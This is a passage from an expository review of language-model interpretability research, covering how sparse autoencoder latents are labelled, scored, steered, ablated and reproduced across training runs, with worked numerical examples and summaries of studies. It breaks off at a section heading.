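After a language model labels a latent from passages that activate it, researchers can use the same model to score the label, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes. The model receives other passages and uses the label to predict how active the latent will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and around 0 if they are unrelated.

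A high score can hide a poor match. Suppose that researchers run a model on 10 million tokens, of which 10,000 concern dogs. A latent is active on 1,000 tokens, and 900 of these concern dogs. Two numbers describe the match:

precision = 900 / 1,000 = 0.9

recall = 900 / 10,000 = 0.09

Suppose a latent is active on 900 of the 10,000 tokens about dogs and on 100 other tokens. It is inactive on 91 per cent of the tokens about dogs, but if the 100 other tokens produce only weak activity, the passages with the highest values will all concern dogs, and "dog" will look like a perfect label. The latent's intersection over union (IoU) would be 900 / 10,100, or 0.089, more than twice the threshold for a detector in network dissection.

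Scoring the label on new text may not reveal the problem. Suppose the test uses 100 tokens on which the latent is active and 100 random tokens on which it isn't. The label "dog" is right for about 90 of the active tokens. Only about one in 1,100 of the inactive tokens concerns dogs, so the label is usually right for all 100 of those. That makes it right for about 95 per cent of the tokens, even though recall is only 0.09. To measure recall, researchers have to start with tokens about dogs and count how many activate the latent.

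A latent with low recall can still be useful. It may respond to something narrower than its label, such as dogs at shows, in which case a more specific label would have both high precision and high recall. Or other latents may respond to the remaining passages, in which case "dog" would describe the group better than any one of them.

### How accurate the labels are

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested labels on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. It used a separate autoencoder for each of the model's 32 layers. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 latents, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels.

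Some labels described their latents well. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in English and on related words in German and Japanese translations. It was also more active on sentences more closely related to coffee, but it missed some specialist terms, including "portafilter" and "crema".

Other labels failed in several ways:

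- **Wrong sense.** A latent labelled as responding to exposure to hazards or influential experiences was also strongly active on "exposure" in photography.
- **Spelling.** A latent labelled "Morocco" was active on "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals".
- **Dependence on context.** A latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone.
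- **Near-constant activity.** A latent labelled as responding to discussions of climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

The study also compared five latents in one layer whose labels all mentioned coffee. For each label, the researchers chose ten terms that should fit it better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for the latent about café culture. If the labels captured real differences, each list should have activated its own latent more than the other four, after rescaling. Only two of the five lists did.

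These examples show that a plausible label isn't enough to predict a latent's behaviour. The near-constant latent is an especially clear case, because its strongest activations might all be on text about climate change even though almost all of its activity is on other text. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show what share of labels are wrong.

### Treating concepts as sets

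Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, turn these comparisons into a general account. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. Judging a label then means comparing two sets. They distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of match:

- **Detection.** The latent is active on everything in the concept's set, apart from cases with zero probability. It may be active on other things too.
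- **Separation.** Within the data, the latent is active on everything in the concept's set and on nothing else.
- **Approximation.** The match also holds outside the data, across the whole space of possible activations, with a total error no larger than a chosen amount ε.

Detection alone is a weak result, because a latent that is always active detects every concept. The "dog" latent in the example above fails even this test because it misses 9,100 tokens. It also wrongly includes 100, for a total separation error of 9,200 tokens. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the 10 million, but a latent that was never active would have an error of only 0.1 per cent. For rare concepts, a more informative measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

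F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the "dog" latent, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.09 / 0.99, or about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

Zhang and colleagues also prove when a latent can match a concept. Each latent in a standard autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can separate a concept only if some flat boundary puts the whole concept on one side and everything else on the other. If other concepts surround the concept, researchers need several latents and must count an input as an instance of the concept only when all of them are active. In a test with artificial data, the F1 score for a surrounded concept rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven.

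In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether latents in 36 autoencoders trained on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B matched a simple concept, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they found the latents that responded to at least 70 per cent of tokens beginning with that letter, then chose the one that responded to the fewest tokens overall. Only 5 per cent of the chosen latents closely matched their letter. The one for "b" also responded to tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. They conclude that the autoencoder had learned a similar concept, roughly "the letter near the start".

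Latents also missed tokens they should have included. In one autoencoder, the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens beginning with that letter. Of these, 306 activated a different latent, which responded to the fragment "st", including in "estanding". A person who knows a word begins with "st" can infer that it begins with "s", but the "s" latent didn't reflect that relation.

The account can also describe sets that people have no word for. Zhang and colleagues discuss Nick Cammarata's proposal that an InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats and cars detects a shape they share. If so, the unit seems to combine unrelated things only because people sort the images by object rather than by that shape.

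Treating concepts as sets, however, makes it impossible to distinguish concepts with the same extension, such as "dog" and "Canis familiaris". Similarly, if every basketball in a dataset is orange and nothing else is, a latent for "orange" separates basketballs from everything else perfectly. Approximation doesn't solve this, because it counts activations outside the concept's known region as non-members. A latent that correctly responded to green basketballs could therefore score lower for doing so.

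### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* takes its title from a latent in layer 29 of Llama 3.1. The latent's automatic label is "references to coffee", but it activates on "coff" more generally, including in "coffin". It might represent coffee and activate wrongly on "coffin", or it might correctly represent the letters "coff". This is an example of the disjunction problem in a real model, and a list of the words that activate the latent can't show which interpretation is right.

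The researchers looked for further evidence by steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's contribution while the model writes. Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with text about a coffin. When the latent was strongly suppressed, at a coefficient of −20, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

Suppressing the latent made the model avoid the word "coffin" in text about a funeral while keeping the meaning. This is the expected result if the latent represents the letters "coff", whereas suppressing a latent for coffee should not have affected the text. The study concludes that the latent represents the character sequence. On this interpretation, the latent is correctly active on "coffin" and its label is wrong.

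Steering didn't always give such clear results. Raising the well-behaved coffee latent changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, as expected. But raising a tennis latent changed its stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A latent labelled as being about coffee's health effects produced coffee at a coefficient of 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. Steering generally worked best in the middle layers. Changes to early layers often made the output chaotic, and changes to late layers had little effect. The result for "coffin" is therefore suggestive, but it would be stronger if it held across many prompts and coefficients.

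### Which of Harding's criteria this evidence can meet

Records of what activates a latent can meet Harding's first criterion, information, if the latent's value predicts the property on independently chosen examples and not just in the few passages that activate it most. In the 10-million-token example, knowing whether the "dog" latent is active removes only about 7.5 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a token concerns dogs. Researchers should also check that latents from a network with random weights don't score equally well.

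Network dissection and automatic labels provide no evidence for the second criterion, use. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* cites a result from Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a latent's activity predicted the effect of removing it much less accurately than an estimate based on its influence on the output. TCAV comes closer to testing use, because it calculates how the output would respond to a change in the activation. But Harding requires other properties to stay fixed, and moving along the vector for "basketball" may also change the information about orange.

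This evidence can only supply possible cases of misrepresentation, the third criterion. A latent's activity on "coffin" would be an error about coffee if later layers used it as a sign of coffee, for example by making "espresso" more likely in a passage about a funeral, and if lowering the latent corrected the mistake. Testing this requires an experiment on how the rest of the network uses the latent.

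## Evidence from changing features and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and compare the outputs before and after. A difference shows that the change mattered, but finding out why, and whether a human concept explains it, takes more careful experiments.

### Removing, replacing and amplifying

Suppose that a latent's direction d is (0.6, 0.8), the activation h is (2, 1) and the latent's value is 2. Researchers can intervene in three ways:

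- **Ablation** removes the latent's contribution, which leaves h − 2d = (0.8, −0.6). If the network gets worse at something, it was relying on that contribution.
- **Patching** replaces an activation, or part of one, with its counterpart from another input. If the latent's value is 5 on the other input, the new activation is h + (5 − 2)d = (3.8, 3.4). If the output changes to suit the other input, later layers can use what the replaced part carries.
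- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction or fixes the latent at a chosen value. Fixing it at 20 gives h + (20 − 2)d = (12.8, 15.4). If the output changes, the direction can influence it, but may not do so at normal values.

The steered activation in this example is about nine times as long as the original. Patching a single latent at least sets it to a value that it takes on some real input, although the combination of that value with the rest of the activation may not occur on any real input.

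### Single units and the capital of Texas

Freiesleben cites experiments from 2018 in which researchers removed single units from an image classifier. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on a class by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in one case. The average loss is small for a unit that supposedly represents something the class depends on. Other units may carry the same information, as the many "airplane" units in ResNet suggest, or the removed unit may detect only one part of the object.

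A unit's response to a concept also doesn't show how much the network's performance depends on that unit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that how selectively a unit responds is sometimes a poor predictor of this dependence.

Patching allows a more demanding test than ablation because researchers can predict what the new answer will be, not just that it will be worse. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers analysed the model with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a component's output from its input. They found a group of latents for Texas, although the prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas".

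Suppressing this group and activating the corresponding latents for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Swapping in other places, including British Columbia and the Byzantine Empire, also produced the matching capitals, though the latents for places outside the United States had to be activated more strongly. The reported swaps all worked, but they were variations on a single sentence, so they don't show how often swaps would work on other questions.

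The result is better evidence of a concept than a list of passages about Texas would be. The part of the model that finds a capital also worked with states that did not come from the prompt, the kind of recombination Evans's generality constraint requires. The Texas latents were also active without the word "Texas", but this is only a mild test of thinking about something absent, because "Dallas" is so closely associated with the state. The researchers had grouped the latents by hand, so the experiment supports the claim that the group represents Texas, not that any one latent does.

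RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, uses similar swaps on a larger scale. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model completes "The city of Paris is located in the country of". Researchers transfer in part of the activation from the same sentence about Tokyo. The swap succeeds if the model answers "Japan" but its answers about Paris's language and continent stay the same.

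This control resembles Harding's requirement to hold other properties fixed, but it fits badly with some theories of concepts. Someone who came to believe that Paris was in Japan should conclude that it was in Asia. If the model still places Paris in Europe after the swap, the swap has isolated one stored fact, but the changed state does not support an inference that conceptual role theories would expect. A swap that also changed the continent would fail the benchmark, even though it might be better evidence of a concept.

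Hoang and colleagues used an automatic search to find the latents needed for these country swaps in Gemma-2-2B. The search selected 12,900 latents in one type of autoencoder, 2,828 in another and 3,654 in a third, out of about 65,000 in each. The number needed therefore depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The selected latents cover many countries, so these totals don't show how many any one country needs.

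### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a latent that responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. They fixed the latent at ten times the highest value they had observed. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic briefly released a steered version to the public, which mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

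Such a specific result counts against broader labels, such as "bridges in general" or "San Francisco". Amplifying a latent for either of those would probably have produced a wider range of subjects. But steering doesn't help decide between "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "text about the Golden Gate Bridge", because amplifying a latent for either should produce more text about the bridge.

No ordinary passage raises the latent to ten times its maximum, so the experiment shows how later layers respond to an extreme activation. They may respond differently to normal values. Moving the latent between two values that it takes on real text would better test how the model normally uses it.

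### Steering compared with simpler methods

The bridge was a single example. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering with latents works for concepts in general. It used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic labels of existing latents. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model scored each answer.

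The answer received 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" scores badly. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

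They also measured how well each method detected the concept in text, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a method gives a higher value to a random passage containing the concept than to a random passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
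| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is one of the simplest ways to find a direction for a concept. Researchers average the activations for texts that contain the concept, do the same for texts that don't, and subtract one average from the other. This method beat the latents at both tasks.

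How well a method detected concepts had little to do with how well it steered the network, and this is the more interesting result for the question of representation. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. A probe only needs to tell two sets of activations apart, and may do so partly by cancelling out unrelated activity. Moving an activation along the probe's direction may therefore put the network in a state quite unlike the one the concept normally produces.

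Wu and colleagues attribute part of the latents' poor performance to their labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up by labelling latents with the tags that users give their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, which cover subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent was active, and used that share to predict tags such as "baseball". They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, after excluding rare tags and latents with little apparent influence on the output.

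Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents and labels came close to LoRA's AxBench score on several forums, though prompting still did better. A random sample of 100 latents with their original labels performed about as badly as AxBench had reported. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a typical latent steers poorly under its automatic label, but some latents steer well under a label that independent data support.

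Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, from 20 values. They present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for every latent. But Wu and colleagues report that they also chose the strength separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The choice of latents and labels is a more plausible explanation.

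One of their checks bears on Harding's first two criteria, information and use. When they stopped selecting latents for influence on the output, the results changed only modestly, so latents that matched a tag well also tended to steer the output towards it. This is some evidence that information and influence go together, at least for the best-matched latents.

Steering scores still measure representation only indirectly. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage, and a state might represent baseball accurately even if amplifying it spoils the text. Prompting beats steering because developers train models to follow instructions, so its higher scores aren't evidence against a latent's label. A low steering score is stronger evidence against the label when the steered text is fluent but about something else.

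### What a latent does to the next word

If a latent's label should cover its effects as well as its causes, researchers need a way to describe those effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) starts with the model's weights, without running any text. In its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, using a separate direction for each token. How closely a latent's direction matches a token's direction suggests how much the latent raises that token's score.

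Suppose the latent's direction is (0.6, 0.8), the direction for "ice" is (1, 1) and the direction for "bread" is (1, −0.5). Each unit of the latent's value then adds 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to the score for "ice" and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the score for "bread". This calculation leaves out the effects of later layers on the activation, so the prediction needs an experimental check.

Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling, the model's own representations of those tokens were similar, and the latent's effect was concentrated on few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 were semantic, averaged over layers. In Llama 3.1, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. The cut-offs came from the median latent in one layer, so these shares partly depend on that choice.

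Many early latents in Llama 3.1 matched particular input tokens on the encoder side, which determines when a latent becomes active. But a latent that activates on a word does not necessarily make the model more likely to write that word. A label based on when a latent is active may therefore describe the input accurately without describing the latent's effect on the output.

To check their predictions, Liu and Deng removed 100 semantic latents per layer, each on the passage that activated it most. They compared each one with a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position. In 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs, depending on the layer, removing the semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing the other latent did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

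The weights therefore predict real effects, but the test cannot show that those effects are semantic. One latent in Gemma-2-9B raises the scores of "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice", which suggests a concept of cold. Another raises those of "Ex", "EXC" and "exh", which are alike only in spelling. Both meet the test's standard, which counts similar spelling in a latent's favor. The second resembles the "coff" latent in Llama 3.1.

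A concept should also affect the output differently in different sentences. Hoang and colleagues measured this by removing the same latent in up to 64 contexts. For each context they calculated

Δ = scores without the latent − scores with the latent

Both sets of scores were computed using the autoencoder's reconstruction, so that its reconstruction error wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the latent. Each Δ is a vector with one number per vocabulary token, and two of them can point in the same direction, opposite directions or unrelated ones.

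Of the latents selected by the country swaps, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse. Only 25 of these had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Most of the rest showed no clear pattern. The study covered one layer of one small model, so the proportions may differ in other layers or models.

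This inconsistency makes steering harder, but it is ambiguous evidence about whether a latent represents a concept. If a latent represents France, removing it should lower the score of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and that of "French" after "People in France speak". These effects differ because the concept contributes to different inferences. But a latent with no coherent role would also have inconsistent effects. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to predict the effect in each context before removing the latent. If the latent represents France, knowing that label should make their predictions more accurate.

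### Latents that serve several tasks

If one latent represents a concept, the model should be able to use that latent in more than one task. Hoang and colleagues looked for this reuse in tasks where the prompt supplies the rule. In one task, the model had to find an earlier sequence of random words and copy the word that came next. In another, the prompt gave labels to pairs of words, and the model had to spot a pair in a new list and give its label. They selected latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples for a task.

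With one type of autoencoder, they found five latents for copying and nine for labelling. Four latents were in both sets, an intersection over union of 0.40. None of the latents selected for these tasks, or for two similar ones, was also selected for the country swaps.

A latent that is active on nearly every prompt would also appear in several tasks, so the overlap alone proves little. Ablation is a better test. On examples the model had originally got right, removing the nine labelling latents together reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other latents with similar levels of activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The effect was smaller with another autoencoder, where removing the five copying latents lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

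These latents seem to contribute to an operation, such as finding an earlier match, more than to any particular subject. The same latent can help the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, raising the scores of different words each time. Looking for a shared topic in the passages that activate the latent would miss this. People have concepts of copying and matching, but the experiment doesn't show that the latents represent those concepts. They may just take part in the copying, as Ramsey's firing pin takes part in firing a gun.

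### Causal relevance and causal role

Ablation shows that part of a network is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the output. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers often infer from this the part's causal role, which is what it contributes when the network works normally. They use studies of zebra finches to show why this inference is risky. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the bird's song, but permanently destroying the same region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The sudden change disturbs other regions that normally receive signals from that region, so the initial loss of song exaggerates what the region itself does.

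If removing a latent from a language model has little effect, that is weak evidence that the latent has a small role, because later parts of the model may partly compensate. This self-repair can occur after researchers remove an attention head, and its amount varies between inputs. Suppose that a "dog" latent adds 3 to the score of "barked", and that a later component adds 2.5 when the latent is missing. Removing the latent then lowers the score by only 0.5.

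Measuring what happens inside the model helps with both problems. Researchers can record whether later components change their contribution after the ablation, and can predict beforehand which quantities should change and which should not. For example, a "dog" latent that contributes to an inference about barking should affect the states involved in that inference.

Hu and colleagues include this advice in five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms:

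1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a unit, a latent or a whole circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish the information a state carries from the information the network uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.
4. Find out how the parts depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the original choice of part if something else is more stable.

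They add that every result depends on how researchers measured it. As an example of parts that depend on each other, they describe an experiment on mice planning a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side of a brain region, its activity returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Only the two interventions together revealed that each side could restore the other. Researchers can test two latents in the same way, by removing them both separately and together. If the model still recognises dogs when either latent is removed, but not when both are, each can stand in for the other, and testing them only separately would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

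*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that refuse harmful requests. If changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can conclude that the intervention affects refusal on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompt. Similarly, if steering a latent makes a model refuse, the latent might represent harm, rudeness or the phrase "I can't help with that".

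### The triviality objection

Some researchers test a whole procedure instead of a single feature. Suppose they think a network calculates (2 + 3) × 4 by storing the sum and then multiplying it. They run the network on (1 + 6) × 5, take the part of the activation that supposedly stores the sum, and copy it into the first calculation. If they are right, the network should now answer 7 × 4 = 28. If the network's answers match the procedure's for every such swap, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps for which the answers match.

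The stored sum may not have units of its own, so researchers first apply an alignment map. This is a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers, some of which should hold the sum. They swap those numbers and then reverse the function to get an activation that the network can use. Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, passing the test doesn't show which procedure a network uses. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any procedure for the same task, some alignment map will match the two. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the network can produce every possible output from some activation. A sufficiently complicated map can then do the calculation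 that researchers meant to find in the network. Like a lookup table, it identifies the input from the activation, computes what the procedure would do after the swap, and returns an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that a complicated map can match a language model to a procedure the model has not learned. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They matched models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to a procedure for this task on 100 per cent of swaps. They also found matches for small trained models that could not do the task.

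Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older dispute about when a physical system carries out a computation. Hilary Putnam had argued that, by a loose enough standard, any ordinary object implements any simple program. Philosophers hoped to exclude such cases by requiring the object's states to have the right causal relations. The theorem is a stronger version of Putnam's argument because its matches do satisfy causal tests.

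The proof doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed, but the result then depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, a more flexible kind of linear map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such an imitation doesn't show that the real variable is absent, because the network might store it non-linearly.

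Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about computation and representation are best approached through generalisation and prediction. If researchers fit a map on sums below 10 and it still works on sums above 50, it probably hasn't just memorised answers. This test is useful, but it doesn't fully answer the theorem, which guarantees a map that works for every input. The test relies on such maps being hard to find from limited examples.

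Researchers can also compare the trained network with a random one, using maps of equal complexity. Sutter and colleagues found that perfect matches could be achieved with simpler maps as training progressed. This suggests that training makes the information more accessible, and that the complexity of the map is evidence too. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for accuracy.

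*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and a procedure can agree under all corresponding interventions without that agreement showing where the network represents each variable. To call a particular latent "the sum", researchers also need a map that assigns the sum to that latent and not to other parts of the activation.

Ablating or steering a latent is less open to the objection, because the latent's direction is fixed before the experiment begins. But researchers still choose which latent to report. If each of 65,000 latents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test by accident, about 65 would pass. Researchers should choose the latent on one set of inputs and test it on another, as AxBench does when it chooses steering strengths.

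### Freiesleben's challenge and Harding's correction test

Even if latents count as units, none of the experiments above meets Freiesleben's challenge to find units that match human concepts and are essential to those concepts' role in prediction. Jørgensen and Hansen matched single latents to concepts using independent labels, but they amplified the latents instead of removing them. Liu and Deng removed single latents, but only on the passages that activated those latents most, and they measured the effect on one token. Hoang and colleagues found large losses, but these came from removing several latents at once.

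Combining the first two designs would give a direct test. Researchers could remove a latent that matches the tag "baseball", then check whether the model can still answer questions about baseball and whether it still performs normally on cricket and cooking. Self-repair could hide the latent's role, so they would also have to check whether other parts of the model had compensated for its removal.

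Harding's test for misrepresentation is to start with a model's mistake and check whether correcting a feature corrects the output. The experiments above didn't do this. Lindsey and colleagues turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, and Hoang and colleagues removed latents from examples that the model had got right. Steering makes a model write about a subject that the prompt didn't call for, which doesn't show whether the latent was wrong beforehand.

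Joshi and colleagues' discussion of refusal suggests how researchers could apply Harding's test to a latent. Suppose a model complies with a disguised harmful request while a latent named "harmful request" is inactive. Researchers could raise the latent to the value it normally has for undisguised requests. If the model then refuses, that supports the explanation that the latent had failed to detect the harm. They would also have to raise it by the same amount on harmless requests, because a latent that makes the model refuse those too might only trigger refusals. A latent that represents harm should also lead the model to treat the request as harmful in other ways, for example by describing it as harmful.

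## Evidence from repeating the decomposition

Most of the latents discussed so far came from a single sparse autoencoder (SAE). If they are features of the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. But when researchers repeat the training with small changes, many of the latents don't reappear.

### Changing the seed

An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seeds differed.

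Latents have no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose had to work out which ones corresponded. They compared directions by their cosine similarity. For two directions a and b of length 1, this is

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. They paired the latents one to one to make the average similarity as high as possible, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

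In a layer with 768 units, the similarity between two random directions is typically only about 0.04 away from 0, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It is still a loose match, because the two directions are 46 degrees apart.

Even by this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

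Many of the unmatched latents had good labels, although latents that recurred in more SAEs had better labels on average. One unmatched latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 at predicting which passages would activate it. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE would have had no latent for these citations.

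The standard type of SAE, which penalises the sum of the latents' values, gave more consistent results than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the highest values and sets the rest to 0. Paulo and Belrose also learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the widely used Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting point.

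### Latents that vary within a shared space

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For each of the 16,384 latents in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had such a match in about three-quarters of them. They classed 52 per cent of the latents as stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and 10 per cent as unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 per cent. With longer training, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

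This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model, used half as many latents and matched only the decoder's directions.

Stable and unstable latents also differed in what they responded to. The automatic labels mentioned parts of words for 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones. Unstable latents were active less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. The latents that reappear most reliably after retraining are therefore better candidates for features by the criterion of use.

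An unstable latent may still reflect something in the network. Two maps can describe the same positions using different axes, one measuring how far north and east they are and the other how far north-east and north-west. Similarly, two SAEs might use different directions to describe the same subspace, a flat region of the activation space such as a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions needed to describe one SAE's unstable latents also described those of the other SAEs well.

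They reproduced the effect with artificial activations built from 100 known features. The directions of 80 features were spread across a 32-dimensional space, and those of the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, even though all 20 features existed in the data.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper, also predicts that SAEs will agree more reliably on subspaces than on single directions within them. Features that are curved or need several dimensions could create the same ambiguity. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents effectively spanned about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions. A region that large could contain many features, so finding it again doesn't support any particular label. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown every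 unstable latent arises this way.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many latents an SAE should have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether any size gives a canonical set of latents, meaning one that is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its latents don't break down into simpler ones).

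"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests for completeness by moving latents from larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into smaller ones, using eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

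They found many latents that added information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar. Reconstruction error was higher on passages where this latent was active than on other passages, by 0.59 for the smaller SAE but only 0.29 for the larger one.

To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given the labels of a latent's entries, it picked that latent's label from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

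These entries don't define Einstein, because apart from the capital E, most of them fit Max Planck equally well, and the meta-SAE captured only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. A theorist such as Fodor could accept that the direction for Einstein overlaps with the direction for scientists and still hold that the concept of Einstein has no parts. The result is evidence against treating latents as the simplest units of the network's activity, but it doesn't show that the concepts they stand for are complex.

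### Six directions or nine

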